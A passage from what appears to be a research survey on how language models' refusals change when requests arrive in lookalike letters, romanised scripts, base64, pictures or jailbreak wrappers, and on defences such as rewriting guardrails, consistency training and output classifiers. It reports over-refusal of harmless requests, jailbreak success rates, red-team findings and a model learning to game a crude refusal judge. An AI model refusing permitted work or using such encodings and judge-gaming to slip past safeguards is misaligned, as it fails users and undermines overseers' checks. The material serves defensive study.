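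The experiment did not include a condition with lookalike letters but no template, so it doesn't show how Llama would treat someone who pastes in a sentence with a few stray Cyrillic letters and says nothing about encoding.

Packaging affects larger models too. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built harmless requests in 60 languages by taking harmful ones and replacing the words that made them harmful. They then put requests inside jailbreak wrappers, which are texts of the kind people use to get around refusals:

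| Model | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, in a wrapper | Harmful answered, in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 13.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.5% | 31.1% | under 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 26.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31.8% | 56.0% | 0.2% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 5.3% | 31.8% |

Qwen was almost perfectly safe when requests came in wrappers, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones. Gemma kept both errors fairly low, so a model can resist wrappers without refusing everything inside them. The refusal rates for harmless requests are probably overestimates, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time.

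### A different encoding, and more training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeated their test with the bold alphabet that Unicode provides for mathematics. Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones, a gap of 18 points instead of zero. Qwen refused 86% of the harmful requests and 9% of the harmless ones, a gap of 77 points, close to its result in plain text. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused all 200 requests.

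How much of the gap a model loses depends on both the model and the encoding. In the same runs, Tülu's gap was similar in the two encodings, 38 points in bold and 42 with lookalikes, but for different reasons. With lookalikes it refused half of the harmless requests, while in bold it refused only 6% of them but also only 44% of the harmful ones.

The developers of Tülu 3 published a copy of the model after each stage of its safety and skills training, so researchers can check whether more training repairs the problem. They first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

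| | After example answers | After paired answers | After checked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain: gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Lookalikes: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Lookalikes: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Lookalikes: gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Difference between the gaps | 35 | 50 | 34 |

Training helped people who send harmless requests in lookalike letters, cutting refusals of these requests from 79% to 48%. Refusals of harmful requests in lookalike letters fell by only five points, which may be chance, so a test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement. But the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew by about as much in plain text, so the model was still about as much worse at telling the two apart in lookalike letters as it was before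 training.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, with one main encoding and one training pipeline, and they make no claim about the largest models. With 100 requests in each condition, differences below about 15 points are unreliable. The study addresses whether a test can detect that a model refuses everything, but takes no position on whether a model should refuse lookalike text.

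Few researchers have looked for this error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked eleven papers on transformed harmful requests and found that only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), reported how often models flagged harmless requests in the same encodings. The rate reached 40% for one model. The two best-known benchmarks of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but none that are encoded.

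### Writing one's own language in Latin letters

Unusual formats include the everyday writing of millions of people. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five models on 520 harmless and 210 harmful prompts, in standard Arabic and in Latin letters (Arabizi). About half of the harmless prompts were on sensitive subjects. The harm gaps follow from the refusal rates they report:

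| Model | Harmless refused: Arabic | Harmless refused: Arabizi | Harmful refused: Arabic | Harmful refused: Arabizi | Gap: Arabic | Gap: Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8% | 45.0% | 94.8% | 70.0% | 84.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0% | 49.6% | 94.3% | 83.8% | 78.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0% | 14.6% | 86.2% | 22.9% | 80.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 8.3% | 88.6% | 30.0% | 84.6 | 21.7 |
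| Fanar 9B | 5.8% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 43.8% | 87.5 | 40.5 |

Every model became much worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. ALLaM and Llama each refused nearly half of these harmless questions when they were written in Arabizi. Fanar refused even fewer of them in Arabizi than in standard Arabic, but it also refused fewer than half of the harmful ones. ALLaM also refused 31.3% of the harmless prompts in Egyptian Arabic, almost three times its rate in standard Arabic.

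The Arabizi figures are approximate. Another model wrote the Arabizi versions, and reviewers rated 22 of a sample of 30 as natural or mostly natural. The refusal judge was also right only 77.5% of the time in Arabizi, compared with 90% in standard Arabic.

Zbib and colleagues also showed how quickly training can make a model refuse almost everything. When they trained ALLaM only on examples of refusals, the share of harmless prompts it refused on a larger Arabic test rose from 19% to 99.9% within ten steps. When they trained it on 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals, it refused 16.5% of harmless prompts and 92.3% of harmful ones. But the harmful examples were in standard Arabic, and the benefit hardly carried over to Arabizi, where the model still refused 43.3% of harmless prompts.

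Guard models can make the same mistake. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.0% of safe prompts in Bangla script and 19.8% of the same prompts in Latin letters. Most of these prompts were customer-service questions based on product reviews, such as how to ask a seller for help with an item that isn't durable. The share of unsafe prompts it detected rose much less, from 42.7% to 48.2%.

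Part of the difficulty is that Latin spelling merges sounds that Bangla script keeps apart. For example, several consonants all become "s", and long and short vowels can look the same. Kabir and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity leads models to misread prompts. Even so, a small classifier they trained on all the written forms missed only 0.4% of unsafe prompts in Latin letters and was accurate on safe ones, although its training and test prompts came from the same sources.

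Counting only false alarms is as misleading as counting only refusals of harmful requests. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements and on harmless ones that resemble hate. One system, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 22.7% of the harmless statements in romanised Hindi and at least 40% in every other language. But it also missed 72.1% of the hateful statements in romanised Hindi that contained no slurs or insults, more than in any other language. It flagged few statements of either kind, probably because it understood little romanised Hindi, so its low false-alarm rate doesn't mean it treated Hindi speakers best.

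None of these experiments measures refusals of romanised Urdu.

### Is over-refusal worse outside English?

Evidence is mixed on whether models refuse harmless requests more often in some languages than in others. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models often refused around half of its harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and six African languages, though prompts in the African languages got more replies that missed the point. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts mentioned race or ethnicity, so the model may have been reacting to particular English words.

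Leading models rarely refuse questions that don't resemble harmful ones, at least in the nine languages tested by *HealMed* (2026). *HealMed* put medical questions to four commercial models. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and 2.0% in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%.

It is also unclear whether dialect matters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts with African American English and 39% of those with standard English. Many of these refusals were reasonable objections to judging a person from a tweet. Two other models refused almost nothing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B refused less often when users wrote in a dialect than when they stated their identity outright.

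When nearly all messages are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a filter's flags wrong. *SITO* (2026) found that a commercial safety filter flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts and 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian texts, though the difference may come from the particular texts. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 80 of the harmful ones. If it also flags 1.3% of the 9,900 harmless messages, it raises about 129 false alarms alongside the 80 correct flags.

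### People who work with unusual or harmful text

Some people have to send text that looks suspicious. Translators, for example, may need to accurately translate threats in a court document or news report. Neuwinger and colleagues note that a model with strong safety training is likely to refuse even to translate a harmful prompt. This hindered their research and is one reason they translated templates with the harmful words removed.

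Moderators have similar trouble. They may need to know what a coded insult means, and refusing to explain it protects nobody. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small guard flagged about 65% of counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it, and 52% of slurs that members of a group used among themselves in a friendly way. Developers built this guard to judge requests to chat systems, not social media posts, but moderators who paste such posts into a chat system would face this kind of guard. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models wrongly refused requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate much more often in Spanish than in Chinese.

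People who use assistive tools may also send odd-looking text. Dictation software mishears words, and someone who types with a switch or an eye tracker may make unusual errors. Screen readers often handle decorative Unicode letters badly, so a blind user might paste a post in mathematical bold into a chat system and ask what it says. Llama refused 41% of harmless requests in bold, so it might refuse this one too, although those requests came with the template. None of the benchmarks above includes these users.

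Programmers use words such as "kill" and "attack" in technical senses, and their code may contain encoded data. Security specialists also need help with tasks that resemble an attacker's. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

A developer may deliberately accept some false alarms. For Claude Fable 5.1, which is more capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and says its classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's safeguards.

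## Where should the equivalence be enforced?

After deciding which inputs count as the same, a developer has to choose where in the system to apply that decision. A program can clean up the characters before the model reads them. A second model can rewrite the request in plain English for the system to judge. The developer can also train the main model to treat equivalent inputs alike, or add a classifier that judges the reply regardless of how the request was written.

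Where the equivalence is enforced also affects people with harmless requests. If a model refuses a question about eggs because of how it is written, adding another check that can only block requests will not get the question answered.

### Cleaning up the text

The mildest clean-up is Unicode's NFC, which doesn't change what the text says. Some models need it because, according to *TokSuite* (2025), a tokenizer that does no normalization can have two separate tokens that both look like é.

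Lookalikes and invisible characters need a stronger treatment. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-generated text, uses five steps. They run quickly and always give the same result, but each can damage text that a chat system has to answer:

| Step | Possible damage |
|---|---|
| Replace lookalike letters, using a table | "E = hν", with a Greek letter for frequency, becomes "E = hv", where v usually means speed |
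| Replace curly quotes, dashes and fractions with plain characters | "1½ cups" can become "11/2 cups" |
| Split characters into parts and delete accents and similar marks | German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already) |
| Delete invisible formatting characters | Persian words and compound emoji lose the characters they need |
| Reduce runs of spaces to one | Python programs lose the indentation that gives them their structure |

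The third step is the most destructive. Unicode treats ≠ as an equals sign plus a combining slash, so deleting combining marks turns "x ≠ y" into "x = y". It also turns the Vietnamese words "má" (mother), "mà" (but) and "mạ" (rice seedling) into "ma" (ghost).

A detector only has to output a label, so it can tolerate some of this. A chat system could give the cleaned copy to its guard model and the original to the main model. The main model would then respond to the text the user wrote, but its own refusals would still depend on the strange letters.

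The timing of the cleaning also matters. The first version of *DeBERTa-ConPara* cleaned both its training texts and the texts it classified, which removed disguised examples it could have learned from. The current version trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies, which proved an effective defence. The test measured detection of AI-generated text, not refusals.

The experiment with lookalike letters and an announcing template suggests how much cleaning the input could help a chat model. Replacing every lookalike with the original Latin letter would have produced the same requests as the template-only condition, where the four models' harm gaps were 9 to 25 points wider. Llama's gap would still have been small, because it reacted mainly to the announcement, which replacing characters doesn't remove.

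Lookalikes are also common in innocent messages, and *Data interference* (2025) describes their widespread use on social media as a kind of typeface. Restoring the ordinary letters is therefore kinder to these users than refusing their messages. But cleaning doesn't undo translation or paraphrase, and it can reverse an encoding only if the program recognises which one the user chose.

### Rewriting the request and judging the rewrite

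The Structure Rewriting Guardrail, proposed by Broomfield and colleagues, works on the meaning of the request. A mapping C converts any prompt P into a plain English prompt C(P) with the same core intent. In practice C is a language model with instructions to restate the text and any pictures without answering them. If B is the model that the guardrail protects, the system takes four steps:

1. Convert P into C(P).
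2. Get B's reply to C(P).
3. If that reply is a refusal, send it to the user and stop.
4. Otherwise, discard it and send the user B's reply to the original P.

Plain English is the canonical form because models were generally safest when requests were written in it. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 10% of harmful requests typed in English. The rate was 37% to 38% when the words were spread over several pictures, and 50% when the pictures also used a colour-based cipher.

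Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on two of these picture formats, with GPT-4o as both the rewriter and the protected model. A separate scoring tool decided whether each reply was a refusal. They also put 90 harmless instructions into the same formats, and compared the results with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit from Nvidia:

| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
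|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| The rewriting guardrail's verdict alone | 14% | 6% |

NeMo and the rewriting guardrail let through about the same share of harmful requests, but NeMo refused far more harmless ones. With the rewriting guardrail, a harmful request gets an answer only if GPT-4o mistakenly accepts the rewrite and then complies with the original. If these mistakes were independent, both would happen in about 6% of cases (14% × 44%), which matches the result. A harmless request can be refused at either step, which would happen 18% of the time if the mistakes were independent, close to the 17% in the table.

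The design can't stop GPT-4o from refusing a request, because GPT-4o still receives the original prompt. On its own, GPT-4o refused 13% of the harmless requests in their picture form, while the guardrail flagged 6% of the rewrites. Most of those flags were errors by the scoring tool. A system that answered the rewrite instead of the original might refuse fewer harmless requests, but mistakes in the rewrite would then also make the answer worse.

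The rewriter has to interpret requests at least as well as the model it protects. If it can't make out a harmful request, it may produce something vague. B then answers the vague version, the guardrail detects no refusal, and the original goes to a model that may understand it. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriter at least as capable as B. A developer who upgrades the main model but keeps the old rewriter no longer meets this condition.

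Using the same model for both jobs doesn't guarantee a good rewrite either. For example, Llama-3.2-3B converted leetspeak poorly. The models Broomfield and colleagues tested understood 44.8% of typed instructions in Welsh and Tamil but only 2.8% of those in pictures, and the guardrail test included neither.

Even a good rewriter loses some information. If a translator asks for an English version of a threatening letter and the rewriter reduces this to "Write a threatening letter", B will probably refuse. B could also refuse someone who only wants to know what an encoded text says, if the rewriter replaces the question with the decoded text. These losses affect only the verdict, because B answers the original. But when B refuses, the user sees its reply to the English rewrite, so a Tamil speaker may receive the refusal in English.

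For each accepted request, the system also has to generate a long rewrite, a long reply that it discards and the long real reply, while an unguarded system generates only the last. Unless the system generates some of these in parallel, the user has to wait for the first two before the answer starts.

### Training the model to answer both versions alike

Training adds no computation to each request, and it can in principle correct both kinds of error. Ordinary training does not correct them reliably, as successive versions of Tülu 3 showed, so researchers have tried training on pairs.

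At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways to do it. Each pair contains a plain request and the same request in a wrapper, such as a role-play scenario. One method trains the model to give the wrapped request the reply it used to give the plain one:

**loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)**

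Here y is the reply that the model gave to the plain request before this training, and yₜ is its token at position t. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to each token of that reply despite the wrapper. Because the target replies come from the model itself, a developer who changes the policy doesn't have to write a new set of examples.

The other method compares the model's internal activity h:

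**loss = average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped request) − h₀(plain request)‖²**

The average covers token positions t and layers l. h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed, so the wrapped version has to move towards the plain one. Training became unstable when the researchers compared all positions, so they compared only the final tokens that both prompts share.

For training they chose harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in a wrapper, which gave between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. They then tested the models on harmful requests in wrappers (ClearHarm and WildGuardTest) and on harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest and WildJailbreak):

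| Model and training | Harmful answered, ClearHarm | Harmful answered, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained on replies | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained on internal activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
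| Trained on replies | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Trained on internal activity | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Training on replies made Gemini much safer, but it then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. Training on internal activity had a much smaller effect on both safety and refusals of harmless requests. The harmless tests contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the smaller differences, including the drop on XSTest, may be due to chance.

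The model's refusals of harmless requests are unsurprising, since every training pair taught it to refuse a wrapped request. Under the same formula, a developer could also add harmless requests in the same wrappers, with the model's helpful replies as targets. Irpan and colleagues did not try to reduce over-refusals, but they expect that a suitable mixture of training data would.

Both methods would need changes to handle some other transformations, such as translation. An English request and its German translation share almost no tokens, so there would be little internal activity to compare position by position. Training the model to copy the English reply would also teach it to answer German speakers in English, so the target reply would need translating.

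Consistency training assumes that the model already handles the plain request well. If it doesn't, the training can make it consistently unsafe, so Irpan and colleagues used only plain requests that the model had refused. The same problem arises during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its replies and some of the scores are unreliable.

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that some responses can be scored more reliably than others. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question about a harmful request exactly, but a free-form reply needs a judge model. The model in training may then learn to get high scores from the judge without becoming safer.

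Let R_c be the model's average risk on version c of the requests, meaning its reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The obvious way to make the versions agree is to penalise differences between them:

**average of R_c + λ · variance of R_c**

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which shrinks when the gap between versions narrows, even if the model has become less safe. Suppose the model fails on 5% of the multiple-choice versions and 45% of the free-form ones. Cutting the second figure to 35% narrows the gap to 30 points, but so does raising the first to 15%. Both changes reduce the variance by the same amount, but only the cut to 35% lowers the average failure rate.

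Wang and colleagues therefore choose the reliable version as an anchor and replace the variance with:

**Σ (R_c − R_anchor)², summed over every version except the anchor**

Training treats R_anchor as a constant when minimizing this penalty, so the penalty can't push the model to do worse on the anchor. The penalty also discourages free-form replies that score higher than the anchor, since their high scores may only mean that the model has learned to fool the judge.

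They trained Qwen2.5-14B with a common reinforcement-learning method, with and without each penalty. The table gives results for safety questions whose versions came from different models and procedures than the training versions:

| Model | Single versions handled correctly | Groups with every version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| With the variance penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
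| With the anchored penalty | 88.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for comparison | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The right-hand column comes close to measuring the requirement, because a model scores only if it is both consistent and correct. The variance penalty made results worse, as expected from the argument. On mathematics, where a program can check most versions, the penalty did little harm in tests similar to the training data.

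In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning soon earned nearly full marks, but its safety, as measured by a proper judge, had not improved to match. The model trained with the anchor also learned to satisfy the rule, but it scored much better with the proper judge.

The safety questions all derive from AdvBench's harmful requests, so the results don't give a harm gap. The versions also differed in question format and wrapper, not in script or language. Plain English might be a good anchor for other scripts and languages, because judges can be less reliable on forms other than plain English, as they were on Arabizi.

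### Judging the reply

If a model answers a strangely written request in ordinary English, a classifier can check the answer without interpreting the request. The developer still has to decide which answers are harmful, but no longer has to list every way someone might write the request.

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had a model generate examples of each. They then translated, paraphrased and otherwise transformed the examples without changing their meaning, so the training data explicitly included equivalent texts. Using more kinds of transformation generally improved the classifiers.

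The output classifier gives a new score after every token and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. In one test, only 117 of about 10,000 replies had revealed harmful information before the system cut them off.

To see what each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to get past the safeguards:

| System | Prompts that drew a harmful reply |
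|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low partly because many people had changed the question into a more innocent one. The classifiers in this test were also impractical, because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a varied set of attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals of ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

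Output classifiers performed better than input classifiers on transformations missing from the training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is because an unfamiliar request can still produce a familiar kind of reply, and because some transformations make the model's replies worse and odder, which may make them easier to detect.

But some replies make sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found this to be a weakness of classifiers that read only the output. It replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the conversation.

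That classifier was expensive, so they also built systems that screen every conversation cheaply and send only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version the screen is a linear probe on the main model's internal activity. Testers looked for serious weaknesses, meaning a single approach that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Test requests | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary requests refused |
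|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three newer systems had fewer weaknesses per request than the first, and two of them refused far fewer ordinary requests. The counts are too small to rank the newer systems against each other. Skilled testers outside the main programme found approaches that worked on every question for the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

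A refusal rate can be 0.05% overall but much higher for a small group, such as people who write romanised Hindi. The overall rates in system cards can miss such differences too.

Judging replies also doesn't help the translator with the threatening letter, because an accurate translation is itself a threat. A classifier that sees the request can take the purpose into account, but only if it can interpret the request, which may be in an unfamiliar form. A reply in an unusual script or encoding raises the same difficulty.

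### Does combining them add protection?

The four places have access to different information, and only two of them can turn a wrong refusal into an answer:

| Place | What it can see | What it can't see | Can it rescue a harmless request the model would refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the text | Characters | Meaning, or which language the writer intended | Yes, if the letters caused the refusal |
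| Judging a rewrite | The request's meaning, if the rewriter can read it | The reply, and whatever the rewriter left out | No |
| Training | Everything the model can read | Whether its training carries over to a new form | Yes, if the training includes harmless requests |
| Judging the reply | What the model actually wrote | The user's purpose, unless it also reads the request | No |

Adding guards can only increase refusals, so a developer whose model refuses too much unusual writing should start with character handling and training.

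A second check catches more harmful requests only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and the system refuses if either flags the request. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 1% of harmful requests but blocks about 2% of harmless ones. If they always make the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing.

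A system can also refuse only when both checks flag a request. If the checks' mistakes are independent, this would wrongly block only 0.01% of harmless requests, but it would miss 19% of harmful ones. Anthropic's screening systems use a variation on this. Their first stage can flag requests on weaker evidence, because a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of traffic.

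A test of whether combining checks works better than using one has to hold the refusal rate fixed, because a stricter threshold on a single check would also let fewer harmful requests through. Cunningham and colleagues did this by setting every classifier and combination to refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations. Of about 7,000 recorded attempts, averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's stopped substantially more than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers helped much less, because their scores were more alike.

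The weights in the average were chosen on the same data used for the test, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, though equal weights did nearly as well. The probe may also have an advantage with unusual writing because it uses the main model's internal representation of the text. When that model learns a new script, the probe can use what it has learned, although the probe may need retraining to recognise harm in that script.

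Combining similar methods may not work better than using one alone. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on both replies and internal activity, it answered 6.6% of harmful requests and 75.7% of harmless ones, compared with 5.7% and 75.5% when they trained it on replies alone.

Combining checks can add protection, but the evidence covers pairs of methods, mostly in one subject area. None of these studies tested checks at all four places together on rewritten requests. The checks are also least likely to fail independently where a developer most needs them to. If a form of writing is rare in everyone's training data, the rewriter, the guard and the model's own safety training may all fail on it at once.

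A false alarm also does less harm if it doesn't end in a refusal. In July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks one known way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that it might cause more false alarms.

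However, Anthropic lets a less capable model answer most requests that these classifiers flag. A student whose question about cells triggers a false alarm can still get an answer, though perhaps a weaker one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut switches to the weaker model for biology questions by about 85%.

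## How should each transformation be judged, and how can the requirement be tested?

Registries and browser makers have spent more than twenty years deciding which domain names count as the same. Some of what they learned applies to AI systems, but the problems differ in important ways.

### How far the comparison with domain names goes

When some letters in a request are replaced with lookalikes, a person still sees the same request, but a model receives different tokens and may treat the two versions as different requests. The developer has to make the model treat them as the same. Domain registries have the opposite problem, because people can mistake "pаypal" with a Cyrillic а for the familiar name, so a registry has to keep such names apart.

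The person at risk is different too. A browser protects the user who reads the name, so Chrome can show a warning and let that user decide whether to go on. In a chat, the sender may be the attacker, and the victim may never see the conversation. If the sender wants help with a fraud, a warning with an "Ignore" button would not protect the victim.

Domain names are also short, and each has one owner. A registry can refuse a lookalike because somebody already holds the original, and the buyer can choose another name. Nobody owns a question, and developers have no complete list of harmful requests to compare new ones with. Registries also never had to deal with paraphrase, because they compare characters rather than meanings.

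Even so, some lessons carry over. The same characters can be fine in one place and suspicious in another. Chrome shows the Cyrillic "apple" under Russia's Cyrillic domain but not under .com. In a chat, the rest of the message can provide the context that the top-level domain provides in a web address, since a Cyrillic о is normal in a Russian sentence but odd in the middle of an English word.

Rules also need exceptions and revision. The Unicode Consortium writes exceptions into its formula for the characters that a system should accept in names:

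**C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception**

The system keeps the characters that its own naming rules permit and that are also on Unicode's Allowed list of characters in common use. It then adds back any others it needs, such as the dollar sign in a programming language. Unicode's list can change between versions, so the Unicode Consortium also advises developers to have a policy for names that people already hold.

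As milder alternatives to banning a name, the same standard suggests an appeal process for people who want a name with characters outside the list, or a warning when someone looks the name up. Similarly, a chat system could ask the user to resend a strange-looking request in ordinary text. This takes an honest user only a few seconds, and it makes a dishonest user send the request in the form that models usually judge most accurately.

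### Five criteria

Before promising the same verdict for a transformation, a developer needs to answer five questions:

- Does the meaning of the request survive?
- Can the model read the result?
- How often do people with ordinary requests write this way?
- How severe is the harm if the system gets it wrong?
- Can a program compute which inputs belong together?

The table applies four of them. It omits severity because that depends on what the user asks for. A request about a weapon, for example, is equally serious in Hindi and in base64.

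| Transformation | Does the meaning survive? | Can models read it? | Do ordinary users write it? | Can a program compute it? | Reasonable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Yes, unless a clean-up removes joiners that a script needs | Nearly always | Often, without knowing it | Yes, with exceptions for some scripts | Same verdict |
| Lookalikes | Yes in a sentence; short words can be ambiguous | Usually | Sometimes, as decoration or by accident | Yes, given a version of the table and the intended script | Same verdict, with the surrounding text deciding unclear words |
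| Transliteration | Usually | Depends on the model and the language | Very often in some languages | Only under a formal scheme | Same verdict, tested on text that people typed |
| Base64 | Exactly | Many small models can't; some larger ones can | Rarely, and mostly for technical work | Yes | Same verdict if the model can decode it; otherwise ask for plain text |
| Translation | Usually | Depends on the language | Constantly | No | Same verdict in every language the system supports |
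| Paraphrase | Not reliably | Yes | Constantly | No | Same verdict only for pairs that people have checked |

When a program transforms text by a fixed rule, the same input always produces the same output, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives. Maddula's program used a fixed rule for every change, and each base64 text decoded exactly to the original. But its Cyrillic substitutes for a small t and h look more like small capitals, and Maddula didn't check how easily people could read the results.

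Paraphrases are also hard to judge because a change of framing can properly change the verdict. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting. But it should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use that answer too. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" but considers it impractical to withhold everything that someone could misuse. Requiring the same verdict for every rewording that seeks the same information would contradict this policy.

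Putting a sentence in quotation marks can also change how a system should respond, even though the words stay the same, so quoting does not belong on a list of changes that the system should ignore. OpenAI's models should treat quoted text as information and not as instructions, unless the user says otherwise. For example, if someone asks for a German version of "How do I boil an egg?", the model should translate the question and not answer it.

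Whether a model can read a form needs to be measured for each model. In the experiments on refusals, small models often misread romanised Hindi. But *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested questions that mix English with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu, and found no clear pattern in whether models understood native script or Latin letters better. The English words in these questions may have helped, and the models were different from those in the refusal experiments.

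That study also asked people how natural the mixed sentences written by the models were. For Urdu and Marathi, they rated the versions in Latin letters as substantially more natural. For Hindi, they slightly preferred the native script, although they said Latin letters are dominant in informal messages. A tester who calls the native script "plain" and the Latin version "transformed" may therefore have these labels reversed for many users. An equivalence relation avoids this problem because the order of the two versions doesn't matter.

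*The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of WhatsApp messages from patients in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. Patients on WhatsApp may not be typical of people who use chat systems, but these figures are far too high to treat romanised text as rare. Three well-known tests of multilingual question answering contain no romanised text.

The rule should be firmer when the potential harm is more severe. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith prefer good judgement to strict rules in most cases. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three conditions can hold for a request about a biological weapon in a strange script. A mistake over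 a rude poem in the same script does little harm, so a developer can leave more to the model's judgement.

### Is an unusual format a sign of bad intent?

So far the requirement assumes that the form of a request shouldn't affect the verdict. Some people would disagree, because converting a question to base64 takes effort and few people with innocent questions bother. On this view, a system might reasonably be more suspicious of an encoded request, even if the question itself is harmless.

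The opposing view is that a system should judge what the user asks for. OpenAI's 2025 specification is close to this view on unclear requests in general. If a request has both acceptable and unacceptable readings, the model should assume good intentions and normally help, unless something else rules out an answer. It should refuse when the user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would have given someone else the same information. But it should never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. Asking for a readable version of a message is different, because the model is asking what the request is, not why the user made it.

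Both sides are making a claim about probability, and Bayes' theorem shows what it depends on:

**odds of harm, given the form = odds of harm beforehand × (share of harmful requests in this form ÷ share of harmless requests in this form)**

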